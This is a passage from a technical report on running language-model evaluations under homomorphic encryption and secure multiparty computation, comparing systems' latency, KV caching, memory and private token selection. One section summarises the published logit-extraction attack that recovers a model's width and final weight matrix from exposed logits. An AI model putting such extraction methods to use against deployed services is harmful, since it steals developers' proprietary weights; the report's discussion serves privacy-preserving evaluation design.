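| Share bootstraps | 288 | 2,193 | 54 | 2,535 | 1,331 |
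| Cache keys and values | 288 | 732 | 52 | 1,072 | 544 |

The first saving comes from the mask. Without a cache, the server recomputes every position and compares each of the three ciphertexts with 33 positions, for a total of 99 combinations. But the 16 tokens in the first ciphertext can attend to at most 16 positions and those in the second to at most 32, so only 16 + 32 + 33 = 81 combinations can affect the output. Skipping the other 18 saves 18 × 96 = 1,728 bootstraps.

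The second saving comes from filling slots with different scores instead of copies of one score. After the server computes an attention score, copies of it occupy all the slots of its head. AR-HE keeps one copy, gathers the scores for many positions in a single ciphertext, bootstraps that ciphertext and spreads the scores out again. Each of the three context ciphertexts then needs one group of eight bootstraps per layer, or 3 × 96 = 288 groups across all layers.

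With the cache, the layers process only the new position, so the middle term falls from three ciphertexts' worth of work to one. AR-HE stores each key and value with exactly the number of levels attention needs, and no cached step had to bootstrap them again. The total still rises by 96 every 16 tokens, when the context fills another ciphertext.

These runs used random weights, which doesn't affect the timings because the server performs the same operations whatever the values are. However, the encrypted model sometimes chose a different token from the unencrypted one.

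The cache doesn't shorten the prompt step, which took 4,630 seconds. On one H100, the first token therefore arrives after 1.29 hours, and later ones follow at 6.6 per hour. The prompt step could probably be much shorter. It took almost the same time as the 4,622 seconds Kanpak and Unat measured without any optimisation, and in a separate test, skipping useless work and sharing bootstraps cut the time for a 32-token prompt by 81%. With the same reduction, the first token would arrive after about 15 minutes.

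### Projections for larger models

Kanpak and Unat didn't run a larger model, but the formula gives the number of bootstraps for any standard transformer. Wider models fit fewer positions into each ciphertext. Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and vectors of 4,096 numbers, fits four, so a 33-token context takes nine ciphertexts. With 32 layers and a cache, the formula gives 256 × 9 bootstraps for attention, 1,888 for the other operations in the layers and 68 for the work done once per step. The total is 4,260 bootstraps, which would take 1,569 seconds on an H100. Llama-3-70B fits only two positions per ciphertext and needs 15,668 bootstraps, which would take about 5,770 seconds.

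These times of 26 and 96 minutes are lower bounds for AR-HE because they include only bootstraps. For GPT-2 small with a cache, the same calculation gave a time 27% below the measured one. If the gap is the same for the larger models, a token would take about 36 minutes with the 8B model and 2.2 hours with the 70B model.

Each token takes far longer to generate when the context is longer. At 2,048 tokens, the formula gives at least 13.6 hours per token for Llama-3-8B and 68 hours for Llama-3-70B, although Kanpak and Unat checked it against a simulation only up to 128 tokens. Memory runs out at shorter contexts. By their estimate, a 64 GB GPU can hold the 8B model's encrypted data for a context of up to 64 tokens, while the 70B model needs several GPUs at any length. The keys the server needs for rotations and bootstraps take up most of that memory, almost 50 GB before the context is loaded.

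A different design can be much faster. THEMIS, the system presented in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ran all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on a 128-token input in 366 seconds on one H100. AR-HE's formula gives 9.3 hours for a prompt of only 32 tokens on the same model, before optimisation. THEMIS arranges the data in ciphertexts differently and avoids repeatedly converting the same weights into the form that CKKS requires. It was 4.5 times as fast as THOR, an earlier system, with the same model, input, encryption settings and GPU. THEMIS processes only the input, though, so its 366 seconds don't indicate how long a later token would take.

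### Lookup tables for single numbers

ROSETTA deals with the empty slots by using a second encryption scheme, TFHE, alongside CKKS. A TFHE ciphertext normally holds one number instead of thousands. TFHE's form of bootstrapping can look the number up in a table while refreshing the ciphertext, so a server can compute any function of one number without a long series of multiplications.

Softmax shows why neither scheme is best for everything. With 1,024 tokens in the context, a head needs 1,024 exponentials but only one reciprocal, that of their sum. CKKS can compute all the exponentials at once with one polynomial, which can be simple because their range is narrow. The sum has a much wider range, so computing its reciprocal in CKKS takes many rounds of multiplication. Yu and colleagues timed softmax at 44.1 seconds with CKKS alone and 57.9 seconds with TFHE alone, which was slower because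 it had to look up each exponential separately. Computing the exponentials in CKKS and the reciprocal in TFHE took 22.2 seconds.

An ordinary TFHE table has about 2,048 entries, which is too few for a function like 1/x that changes quickly near zero. ROSETTA therefore divides the range into segments, gives each segment its own table, and stores a straight line in each entry instead of a fixed value. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with inputs from 0.1 to 2 and tables of four entries. A single table with equal intervals returns 2.963 for 1/0.22, but the correct value is 4.545. With one table for 0.1 to 0.5 and another for 0.5 to 2, the input 0.22 falls in the interval from 0.2 to 0.3. The line for that interval gives −16.327 × 0.22 + 8.163 = 4.571.

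The server has to do this without learning that the input is 0.22:

1. It compares the encrypted input with each boundary between segments and adds up the encrypted yes-or-no answers. The sum is the number of the segment.
2. It works out the input's interval in every segment and uses the encrypted segment number to select the right one.
3. It evaluates every line in every table at the encrypted input and places the results side by side. It then shifts them by the encrypted interval and segment numbers, which brings the right result to the front without revealing how far it moved.

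The full system uses four segments per function. On a CPU, a reciprocal took 4.8 seconds this way and about 41 to 46 seconds with repeated multiplication in CKKS.

Converting a ciphertext to TFHE and back takes about as long as a CKKS bootstrap, because the two conversions together consist of the same steps. However, the ciphertext comes back with its levels restored, and the matrix product before the conversion can run at a lower level, where every operation is faster. Yu and colleagues take all of this into account by finding the fastest plan as the shortest path through a graph. The graph contains each operation once for every level it could start from, with an alternative route through TFHE for each nonlinear function. The length of a connection is the time for the operation plus any bootstrap or conversion.

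The reported time for Llama-3-8B on one A100, the GPU generation before the H100, is 5.18 minutes per token with 512 tokens of context and 6.79 minutes with 8,000, excluding prefill. The same 512-token step took 2.28 hours on a CPU. The time grows slowly with the context because CKKS still handles the exponentials in bulk. PEGASUS, an older design that sends every nonlinear function to TFHE, took 78.3 minutes at 8,000 tokens.

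### Encrypting only the end of the prompt

Much of a long prompt may not be secret, so *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) encrypts only the last 128 tokens of inputs up to 4,096 tokens long. The server first processes the public tokens without encryption and stores their keys and values as plaintext. It then processes the private tokens under CKKS. The server can multiply encrypted queries by the plaintext keys, which is faster than multiplying two encrypted values. An evaluator could use this method for a test in which a secret question follows published instructions or a public document.

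Park and colleagues also reduce the number of bootstraps by keeping the numbers inside the model small. Language models tend to produce a few very large values, so the server needs polynomials that work over a wide range. Rotating a vector spreads such a value over all its entries. For example, a rotation can turn (0, 0, 0, 10) into (5, 5, 5, 5), which has the same length but half the maximum. Special tokens added at the start of the input also help by absorbing attention that would otherwise produce large values elsewhere. With the narrower ranges, the main part of softmax takes only eight levels and needs no bootstrap. Only the factors for the divisions need bootstrapping, and they fill so few slots that the server can use the spare ones to evaluate parts of a polynomial in parallel.

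Park and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B takes 85 seconds to process the private part of the prompt and 33 seconds to produce each output token on eight RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards. They calculated these totals by timing the model's second layer and multiplying by 32, the number of layers. That layer took 1.025 seconds per output token. A layer of Llama-3-8B took 1.059 seconds, which gives about 34 seconds for the whole model. The totals don't include selecting the next token.

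Slides on the same work by Park and colleagues give 15 seconds for "TTFT" and 1 second for "TBT" on eight newer RTX 5090s. These abbreviations usually stand for time to first token and time between tokens. If they do here, output became 33 times as fast while prompt processing became less than six times as fast. Such a large difference is surprising, so the 1 second may be the time for a single layer, as in the paper.

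### More GPUs

Adding GPUs shortens prefill far more than it shortens a decoding step. When Park and colleagues went from four GPUs to eight, the time per layer of Llama-3-8B fell by 41% for the prompt but only 12% for an output token. Kanpak and Unat ran nanoGPT, a small six-layer model, on H100s and found that using two or four GPUs instead of one cut the time per token by only 11% to 13%. Most bootstraps in a decoding step depend on the result of an earlier one, and 258 of the 337 seconds stayed on the main GPU however many others were available.

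A suite of separate test questions avoids this limit. Kanpak and Unat suggest giving each GPU some of the model's layers, so that the GPUs can work on several requests at once. Each answer would take as long as before, but total tokens per hour could grow almost in proportion to the number of GPUs.

Cerium, by Jayashankar and colleagues, is a framework for running HE on many GPUs. Park and colleagues cite its times for a 128-token input as 295 seconds on eight H100s and 134 seconds on eight B200s, Nvidia's next generation. Like those for THEMIS, these times cover only the first token. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Multi-gpu Framework Enables Encrypted Large-Model Inference, Addressing Terabyte-Scale Memory Challenges*, Cerium matches the speed of CraterLake, a proposed chip for HE. CraterLake had not been built, so the comparison relies on its simulated performance.

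The fastest system so far, Bel-0, also runs on GPUs. The Belgian company Belfort released it on 30 November 2026 as a public demonstration of Llama 3.1 8B under CKKS. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) reports a speed of two tokens per second, more than 20 times that of the best academic prototypes. Bel-0 uses eight B200s and the model's original weights. It also selects each token under encryption, according to *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026).

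At that speed, an answer of a few hundred tokens takes minutes instead of days. But the prompt is limited to 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together to 513. Belfort's *Current limitations* attributes these limits to the encrypted KV cache, which must stay in GPU memory and adds work to every token as it grows. A longer context would require splitting the cache across several ciphertexts and adjusting the precision of the calculations.

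Le Fil IA's *Belfort Labs dévoile Bel-0, un prototype de chatbot chiffré* (2026) reports that running Bel-0 costs over 600 times as much as running an ordinary language model, and that some of its answers were partly or completely wrong. It also reports that the demonstration uses a single secret key stored on Belfort's server, which would let the company decrypt the conversations. To prevent this, an evaluator would have to generate and keep the key, which CKKS allows.

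### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table puts all times in seconds. A dash means that the published results leave out that part or that the value is unknown.

| System | Model | Tokens of context | Hardware | Prompt | Each later token | Basis | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-HE | GPT-2 small | 33 | 1 H100 | 4,630 | 544 | Measured | Selected under encryption |
| AR-HE | Llama-3-8B | 33 | 1 H100 | – | At least 1,569 | Bootstraps only | Selected under encryption |
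| AR-HE | Llama-3-70B | 33 | Several H100s | – | At least 5,770 | Bootstraps only | Selected under encryption |
| Cachemir, original | Llama-3-8B | – | GPU | – | 97 | – | Supplied from outside |
| Cachemir, re-run for ROSETTA | Llama-3-8B | 512 | 1 A100 | – | 490 | Sum of parts | Supplied from outside |
| ROSETTA | Llama-3-8B | 512 | 1 A100 | – | 311 | Sum of parts | Supplied from outside |
| ROSETTA | Llama-3-8B | 8,000 | 1 A100 | – | 407 | Sum of parts | Supplied from outside |
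| Park and colleagues' system | Llama-2-7B | Up to 4,096, last 128 encrypted | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 | 33 | One layer times 32 | Left out |
| THEMIS | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 H100 | 366 | – | Measured | – |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 B200s | 134 | – | First token only | – |
| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 513 | 8 B200s | – | 0.5 | Public demonstration | Selected under encryption |

Cachemir's time per token depends heavily on the test conditions, as its two rows show. Its developers, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), reported 1.61 minutes. ROSETTA's developers measured 8.16 minutes on the same model after rebuilding Cachemir with their own software and encryption settings. Under the same conditions, ROSETTA was 1.6 times as fast as Cachemir, although the two papers' headline figures would make Cachemir three times as fast as ROSETTA.

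Park and colleagues generate a token in 33 seconds, about nine times as fast as ROSETTA's 311 seconds, but they use eight GPUs and ROSETTA uses a single A100. Their total is 264 GPU-seconds per token, not far below ROSETTA's 311. Bel-0 needs only four GPU-seconds per token, on much newer chips, so the number of GPUs alone can't explain its lead.

Several figures also come from adding up the times of separate parts instead of timing a complete token. ROSETTA's developers timed each module separately, and *MOAI* (2026) does the same for Llama-3-8B with an input of eight tokens and no KV cache. Such sums can miss the time spent moving data between modules, and they don't show that the system can process many tokens without running out of memory or accumulating errors.

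Kanpak and Unat estimate that having the evaluator supply the next token would cut AR-HE's server time by only about 2%, and the evaluator would have to stay online for the whole answer. The share of the prompt that the system encrypts is a more serious difference. At its maximum input length, Park and colleagues' system leaves 97% of the tokens readable to the developer, so an evaluator who wants to hide an entire test question must fit it into 128 tokens.

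## Storing earlier tokens under encryption

A KV cache saves more work the longer the answer is. The table shows the total work of answering a 64-token prompt with and without the cache. The attention scores are for one head in one layer.

| Length of answer | Positions, no cache | Positions, with cache | Scores, no cache | Scores, with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 11,350 | 163 | 691,450 | 13,366 |
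| 1,000 tokens | 563,500 | 1,063 | 200,714,500 | 565,516 |

Without a cache, an answer ten times as long requires processing 50 times as many positions and computing 290 times as many attention scores. For long answers, the number of positions grows with the square of the length and the number of scores with its cube. With a cache, the number of positions grows only in proportion to the length, but the number of scores still grows with its square.

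Ordinary software caches each token by appending two vectors per layer, a key and a value, to a list. This is harder under HE because a ciphertext has a fixed number of slots, its layout determines which operations are fast, and it allows only a limited number of operations before it needs refreshing. With secret sharing, the parties can simply keep their shares of each key and value, but computing attention over them takes a lot of time and communication.

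### CryptoGen's two layouts

CryptoGen, by Zhang and colleagues, combines HE and MPC. It uses BFV, a homomorphic scheme that computes exactly on whole numbers, with 8,192 slots per ciphertext.

During prefill, CryptoGen groups the numbers by their position in the vector, so the first entries of all the tokens sit together, followed by the second entries, and so on. A 128-token prompt for GPT-2 small fills twelve ciphertexts this way. A single new token in the same layout would also need twelve ciphertexts, with only one slot in 128 in use. For decoding, CryptoGen therefore puts all 768 numbers of the new token side by side in one ciphertext. Computing one head's query then takes 64 multiplications by weights and 5 rotations, instead of 768 multiplications and 43 rotations.

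The cache therefore has two parts, and the server computes attention scores differently for each. Suppose the query is (2, 1) and the prompt has three tokens with the keys (1, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 4). The prompt part stores the keys' first entries together as (1, 3, 0) and their second entries together as (0, 2, 4). The server copies each entry of the query across all the slots and computes 2 × (1, 3, 0) + 1 × (0, 2, 4) = (2, 8, 4), which gives all three scores at once. The other part stores each generated token's key whole, say (5, 1). The server multiplies it by the query slot by slot to get (10, 1), then uses a rotation to add the two numbers, which gives a score of 11.

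To append a key, the server shifts it to the next free slots, sets all the other slots to zero and adds the result to the last ciphertext in the cache. If that ciphertext holds (5, 1, 0, 0) and the new key is (2, 7), the server adds (0, 0, 2, 7) and gets (5, 1, 2, 7). A key in one head of GPT-2 small has 64 entries, so a ciphertext can hold 128 keys. Without this step, each new key would take up a whole ciphertext.

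Operations also add noise to a BFV ciphertext, which can't be decrypted correctly if it has too much. New keys and values already contain a lot of noise because they come from a long calculation. When a cached ciphertext gets close to the noise limit, the server masks it and sends it to the client, which decrypts it and returns a fresh encryption. In tests with up to 512 tokens, this exchange took less than 1% of the running time.

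Zhang and colleagues report 4.4 to 7.6 times lower latency per token than BOLT for inputs of 128 to 512 tokens. BOLT is a hybrid system from 2024 for tasks such as classification, and it has no cache. To make it generate text, they filled the end of the input with placeholders, replaced one with each new token and ran the whole sequence again. The comparison therefore shows the combined benefit of a cache and a better layout over a system that has neither. Their measurements for a single layer of GPT-2 small, in seconds, show where the time goes:

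| Tokens | BOLT | CryptoGen | CryptoGen's attention products | Rest of CryptoGen's layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.9 | 9.6 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| 128 | 28.4 | 16.5 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| 256 | 81.1 | 33.8 | 24.6 | 9.3 |
| 512 | 225.7 | 65.6 | 56.7 | 8.9 |

On these figures, CryptoGen is only 1.7 times as fast as BOLT at 128 tokens and 3.4 times as fast at 512. BOLT must pad its input to fill whole blocks, which may partly explain why these ratios differ from the headline ones. At 512 tokens, twelve such layers would take CryptoGen about 13 minutes per token and BOLT about 45. Both systems ran on a single 16-core workstation, so a real network link would add to these times.

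With the cache, the time for everything except attention stays at about nine seconds per layer, but attention takes 86% of the total at 512 tokens. Most of the attention time seems to come from the generated tokens. Zhang and colleagues used a 64-token prompt throughout. If the token counts in the table include the prompt, attending to all of it takes 0.6 seconds per layer, and each generated token adds 0.10 to 0.13 seconds, more than ten times as much as a prompt token. A long answer would therefore slow CryptoGen down far more than a long prompt.

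### Cachemir's packing and bootstraps

Cachemir stores its cache encrypted under CKKS and needs no help from the client. Yu and Li use ciphertexts with 32,768 slots, enough for eight copies of a 4,096-number vector from Llama-3-8B. The server interleaves the copies and simultaneously multiplies each by a different part of a weight matrix. A product with a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then takes 512 multiplications and 52 rotations, compared with 4,096 multiplications and 375 rotations with one copy and the remaining slots empty.

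Cachemir interleaves the keys of eight tokens in each ciphertext in the same way. With the two keys (1, 0) and (3, 2), the ciphertext would hold (1, 3, 0, 2), and the query (2, 1) would become (2, 2, 1, 1). One multiplication gives (2, 6, 0, 2). Adding the second half to the first gives 2 and 8, the scores of both tokens.

The values need a different layout because, after the softmax, the attention weights of all the tokens are side by side in one ciphertext. In each layer of Llama-3-8B, Cachemir spreads every token's value over 128 ciphertexts, each with room for 1,024 tokens. To append a value, the server zeroes the slots that belong to other tokens and adds the result to each of the 128 ciphertexts. This adds very little time because it takes only additions and multiplications by unencrypted numbers.

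The cache also gives the server more choice about where to bootstrap. One token's data fits into a single ciphertext for most of a decoding step, so the server can bootstrap inside a layer, such as a normalisation layer, instead of only between layers. Because operations are faster at lower levels, Cachemir restores a ciphertext's levels only when they have run out, and restores only as many as the next operations need. It searches for the fastest bootstrapping plan for one layer and uses that plan in all the others. With this plan, the products for the queries, keys and values take 3.98 seconds on a CPU instead of 13.24.

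Yu and Li added these methods one at a time. The table gives the time for one layer of Llama-3-8B during a decoding step, with a 64-token prompt and 512 tokens in total.

| Version | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|
| MOAI's method, no cache, CPU | 23,332 |
| THOR's method, no cache, CPU | 32,088 |
| With a cache, CPU | 823 |
| With a cache and interleaved packing, CPU | 523 |
| With bootstrap placement as well, CPU | 478 |
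| Complete system, A100 GPU | 3.02 |

The cache alone makes the layer 28 to 39 times as fast, although Yu and Li calculated the times for MOAI and THOR from operation counts instead of running those systems. Packing adds a factor of 1.57 and bootstrap placement a factor of 1.10. In the experiments, 1.98 is the speed-up of the search for a plan, which takes less than half a second with or without the speed-up. In the introduction, however, Yu and Li give 1.98 as the factor by which placement cuts bootstrapping latency.

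The reported 97 seconds per token is 3.02 seconds for each of 32 layers. Of those 3.02 seconds, 0.38 are prompt processing time that Yu and Li spread over the generated tokens. Over 448 generated tokens and 32 layers, this adds up to about 91 minutes for a prompt of only 64 tokens. Each prompt token therefore takes as long as a decoding step, so Cachemir gains nothing from processing the prompt's tokens together.

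### Memory for long contexts

For Llama-3-8B, Cachemir's cache takes up about 17 GB per 1,024 tokens. That is more than 60 bytes per stored number, about 30 times as much as in ordinary 16-bit form. The weights take up hundreds of gigabytes in the form that CKKS requires, but they don't grow with the context. The cache would need about 136 GB at 8,192 tokens, more than the 80 GB on the A100 in these tests, and about 1.7 TB at 100,000 tokens.

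Other systems run out of memory much earlier. In Kanpak and Unat's tests, GPT-2 small with more than 64 tokens of context did not fit on a 64 GB H100, even with the cache. Bel-0 stops at 513 tokens for a similar reason.

Secret shares are more compact. In PUMA's three-server setup, each server holds two 8-byte pieces of every number, so a cache of the same size for 1,024 tokens would take about 4.3 GB per server. The softmax is a bigger problem than memory for long contexts under MPC.

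### Why selecting tokens is expensive under MPC

Many stored tokens have almost no influence on the next one. Zeng, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *MPCACHE* that LLaMA-2-7B could discard almost 60% of a long prompt's tokens after prefill and perform just as well. Less than 20% of the remaining tokens mattered at each step, but the set that mattered changed from step to step.

Ordinary systems can take advantage of this with top-k selection, which ranks the stored tokens by how well they match the current query and uses only the best k. Under MPC, this takes three expensive operations:

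1. The parties compare the query with every stored key, which takes about as many multiplications as computing the attention scores.
2. They rank the results, which takes many secure comparisons.
3. They fetch the chosen keys and values without revealing their positions. For each chosen token, they test its secret position against every position in the cache to get a one-hot vector, then multiply that vector by the whole cache.

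Choosing 256 of 1,024 tokens requires 256 × 1,024 = 262,144 equality tests in the third step alone. Zeng and colleagues report that this step takes 4.78 seconds and 416 MB. In their tests, LongCache, a method that selects individual tokens, took 89.5 seconds using 5% of the tokens and 123.1 seconds using 10%, compared with 75.5 seconds using the full cache.

### How MPCache drops and selects tokens

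MPCache first drops part of the prompt permanently. After prefill, the parties add up the attention that each token received from the last 20% of the prompt, which they can do without exchanging messages. They then rank the tokens by these totals and discard the lowest-ranked ones, which were 70% of the tokens in the speed tests. They do this only once per answer, so it adds little overhead per generated token when the answer is long.

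At each decoding step, MPCache then selects groups of neighbouring tokens instead of individual ones. For long inputs, it first narrows down groups of 32 tokens and then chooses among groups of 16. It summarises each group's keys by taking the largest and smallest value of each entry, then adding 0.6 times the largest to 0.4 times the smallest. For the keys (1, 4) and (3, 2), the largest values are (3, 4) and the smallest are (1, 2), so the summary is (2.2, 3.2). The group's score is the dot product of the query with this summary. A more accurate score would use the largest value where the query's entry is positive and the smallest where it is negative, but checking the signs would take more comparisons.

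With 1,024 tokens in 64 groups, fetching a quarter of them takes 0.065 seconds and 1.1 MB, instead of 4.78 seconds and 416 MB. Neighbouring layers also tend to rely on the same tokens, so MPCache makes one selection for every two layers, except at the start of the model.

Zeng and colleagues report that, compared with using the full cache, their method cut latency by a factor of 1.8 to 2.01 and communication by a factor of 3.39 to 8.37 for sequences of 512 to 2,048 tokens. The latency range includes only the best result at each length, and the smallest reduction was by a factor of 1.26. They ran PUMA's three-server protocols on a fast local network and reduced the model's vectors to 1,024 numbers because a full 7B model was too large for their hardware. With a two-party protocol, latency fell by a factor of 1.63 and communication by a factor of 1.79. The latency reduction could be larger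 over a slower network, where sending data takes more of the total time.

The effect on answers depends heavily on the task. The table shows scores for LongChat-7B, a model for long inputs.

| Task | Full cache | 5% of tokens | 10% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several texts) | 31.2 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 82.7 | 75.6 | 82.5 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 17.0 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
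| Qasper (questions about research papers; 8% and 16% of tokens) | 27.6 | 23.9 | 25.0 |
| Passage retrieval (finding a particular passage) | 32.5 | 19.8 | 27.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost less. With an average of 1,024 tokens in use, nine of its eleven scores stayed within one point of the full-cache result, and the other two fell by 2.2 and 3.0 points.

### Can an evaluation drop tokens?

A customer may accept a slightly worse answer to halve the waiting time, but an evaluator wants to know what the model can do, and dropping tokens can make a capable model fail. In the passage retrieval test, using 5% of the tokens lowered LongChat-7B's score by 39%. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that permanently dropping tokens may not suit tasks in which the model must recall something that seemed unimportant earlier.

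Tests of dangerous capabilities often include such tasks. A model trying to break into a computer network, for example, may not need a password until many steps after it appears. MPCache uses the attention patterns at the end of the prompt to choose which tokens to keep, before the model starts its answer, and it cannot bring a dropped token back. The same problem would arise if a system reused the reduced cache for a later question about the same document.

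A failed test with dropped tokens is therefore weak evidence that the full model would also fail. A success is much better evidence of a capability, because dropping tokens takes information away from the model. It isn't perfect evidence, since removing distracting text can also help, and the NarrativeQA scores rose slightly.

The developer and evaluator could measure the loss beforehand by running the model without encryption on public questions of similar length and type, with and without dropping tokens. They would need to leave a safety margin, because the loss can grow quickly as more tokens are dropped. On HotpotQA, dropping 70% of the prompt's tokens after prefill lowered the score only from 31.2 to 30.5, but dropping 75% lowered it to 28.9.

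They could also skip permanent dropping and only select groups at each step. Every token would then remain available, although the model could still miss one if the selection passed over its group. This would be slower because each selection would have to search the whole cache. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, permanent dropping reduced the latency of per-step selection by a factor of 1.42 and its communication by a factor of 2.76. For high-stakes tests, the extra time seems better than the risk of a false result. Short tests don't need dropping at all.

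### Models with a fixed-size state

State-space models avoid a growing cache by keeping a state of fixed size, which they update with each token, instead of storing a key and value for every token. In a simple version, the model multiplies the old state by a decay factor and adds something computed from the new token. With a decay factor of 0.5 and additions of 4, 2 and 6, a state that starts at 0 becomes 4, then 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, then 0.5 × 4 + 6 = 8.

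In Mamba, a family of state-space models, the decay factor depends on the text. Under HE, it is therefore encrypted too, and each token lengthens a chain of multiplications between ciphertexts. Brito (2026), in *Public-Decay Homomorphic State Space Models for Private Sequence Inference*, avoids this by using a fixed decay factor that the server knows. The state takes up one ciphertext regardless of the text's length, whereas Brito estimates that a KV cache for 1,066 tokens would take at least 2,132. On an L40S GPU, processing 128 tokens took 92 milliseconds, compared with 149 for a simplified form of attention that computed only the last token's output.

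The evidence for this design is still limited. Brito tested it on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. It was right about 75% of the time and gave the same answers with and without encryption. The model's weights were public, and the client converted the text into numerical features before encrypting it. In one test that updated the state token by token, the levels ran out after eight tokens. Brito avoided this in longer tests by combining all the tokens in one calculation, which works only when the whole text is known in advance. To generate text, the server would probably have to bootstrap the state regularly, though it would have only one ciphertext to refresh.

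*FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps Mamba-2's text-dependent decay and shortens the chain of multiplications by merging updates. For example, "halve the state and add 2" followed by "halve the state and add 6" is the same as "divide the state by 4 and add 7". The server can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results, and so on, which combines 2,048 updates in eleven rounds instead of 2,048 sequential steps. The parties compute the nonlinear functions under MPC.

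With this method, a twelve-layer Mamba-2 model processed 2,048 tokens in 77.3 minutes on one A100 and 36 minutes on four. Peak memory use on the single A100 was 32.7 GB. The model's accuracy on long-document tasks was close to its accuracy without encryption. However, it produced one prediction per document instead of generating text, and Zhu and colleagues first had to fine-tune it to work with their approximations.

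A developer whose model already has a fixed-size state could build on this work. A developer with a transformer would have to train a different model, and testing that model would provide little information about the original.

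## Choosing the next token and knowing when to stop

Once the model has computed the logits, the parties still have to choose a token, feed it back into the model and decide whether the answer is finished. These steps are almost instant in ordinary software, but under secure computation they take extra work, and each can reveal something about the weights, the question or the answer.

### What each side gets to see

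The evaluator can receive the logits at every step, only the chosen token, or nothing until the answer is complete. The developer shouldn't see the tokens in any of these cases, because an answer often reveals the question.

| Evaluator receives | Evaluator learns about the model | Developer learns | Evaluator stays online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits at every step | Its width and most of the information in its last weight matrix | Number of steps | Yes |
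| One token at every step | What a customer learns | Number of steps | Yes |
| All tokens at the end | What a customer learns | A length fixed in advance | No |

Sending the logits to the client is the simplest option. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025), which presents a protocol for privately checking draft tokens, treats the next-token distribution as an output the client is supposed to see. Sending the logits keeps the prompt secret but exposes part of the weights.

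The leak comes from the last matrix product, which turns a short hidden vector into a long list of logits. Suppose the hidden vector has two numbers, the vocabulary has four tokens, and the columns of the last matrix are (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1). If the hidden vectors at three steps are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 3), the evaluator sees the logits (1, 0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 1, −1) and (2, 3, 5, 1). The third list is twice the first plus three times the second. Every later list will also be a combination of the first two, so the evaluator can tell that the model's width is 2.

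Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this to attack commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They needed slightly more than 2,048 logit vectors to find the width of Pythia-1.4B, which is 2,048. The same vectors also reveal the last matrix, but multiplied by an unknown square matrix. They extracted this matrix from OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20. Those services returned only the top few log-probabilities, but they let users raise or lower chosen logits, which was enough to reconstruct the full list. OpenAI and Google changed their services after learning of the attack.

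An evaluator who receives the logits gets a new vector with every token. Five answers of 1,000 tokens from Llama-3-8B would give 5,000 vectors, which is more than the model's width of 4,096 and probably enough to recover its last matrix. That matrix has 128,256 × 4,096 entries, or about 525 million weights, which is 6.5% of the model. The attack doesn't recover the weights in earlier layers.

Full logits could also help an evaluator check which model took the test. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed that a single full output can identify the model that produced it. An evaluator could compare the test's logits with those of the product on sale, but only if the developer accepted that full logits leak proprietary information.

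Logits also contain information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits were enough to predict attributes of the input better than chance, with as few as 100 data points. The evaluator already knows its own questions, but it should keep any stored logits away from the developer.

Kanpak and Unat derived how much server time AR-HE would save if the client picked each token instead of the server, making every assumption in favour of the client's help. On GPT-2 small without a KV cache, each token would take 1,062.0 seconds instead of 1,086.1, saving 2.2% of the server's time, but the client would have to stay online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens. With the cache, the 16 tokens would still take about 3.6 hours, including the prompt. For Llama-3-8B with a cache, Kanpak and Unat estimate that the server would save 1.5% of its time and the client would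 have to stay online for 6.9 hours.

Staying online matters much less on a fast system. At Bel-0's two tokens per second, 16 tokens take eight seconds. Protecting the weights is then the stronger reason to select tokens under encryption.

### Greedy choice, temperature, top-k and top-p

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the vocabulary has only four tokens. Greedy choice always takes the token with the highest logit, which is "Paris" here. The other methods draw a token at random, using the probabilities in the table.

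| Token | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 23.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| Paris | 2 | 64.4% | 86.5% | 45.5% | 73.1% | 66.5% |
| a | 0 | 8.7% | 1.6% | 16.7% | 0 | 9.0% |
| Lyon | −1 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0 | 0 |

The temperature divides every logit before the softmax, so lower temperatures favour the most likely token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. "Paris" and "the" together have a probability of 88.1%, so with p = 0.9 the set also includes "a".

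The evaluator and developer should agree on these settings before the test, because they affect the score. A dangerous answer that appears in 3% of samples may never appear under greedy choice or top-k sampling.

### Finding the largest logit

Under MPC, the parties can find the largest logit with a knockout tournament. They compare the logits of "the" and "Paris" and get a secret-shared bit b₁, which is 1 if the logit of "the" is at least as large. At the same time, they compare the logits of "a" and "Lyon" in the same way and get b₂. Here b₁ is 0 and b₂ is 1, but neither party can see these values.

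To carry the winner forward without learning which it is, the parties compute y + b(x − y), where x and y are the two logits. This gives 2 + 0 × (1 − 2) = 2 for the first pair and −1 + 1 × (0 + 1) = 0 for the second. Comparing 2 with 0 gives a third bit, b₃ = 1. The parties then get each token's entry in the one-hot vector by multiplying the bits for its matches:

- "the": b₁ × b₃ = 0
- "Paris": (1 − b₁) × b₃ = 1
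- "a": b₂ × (1 − b₃) = 0
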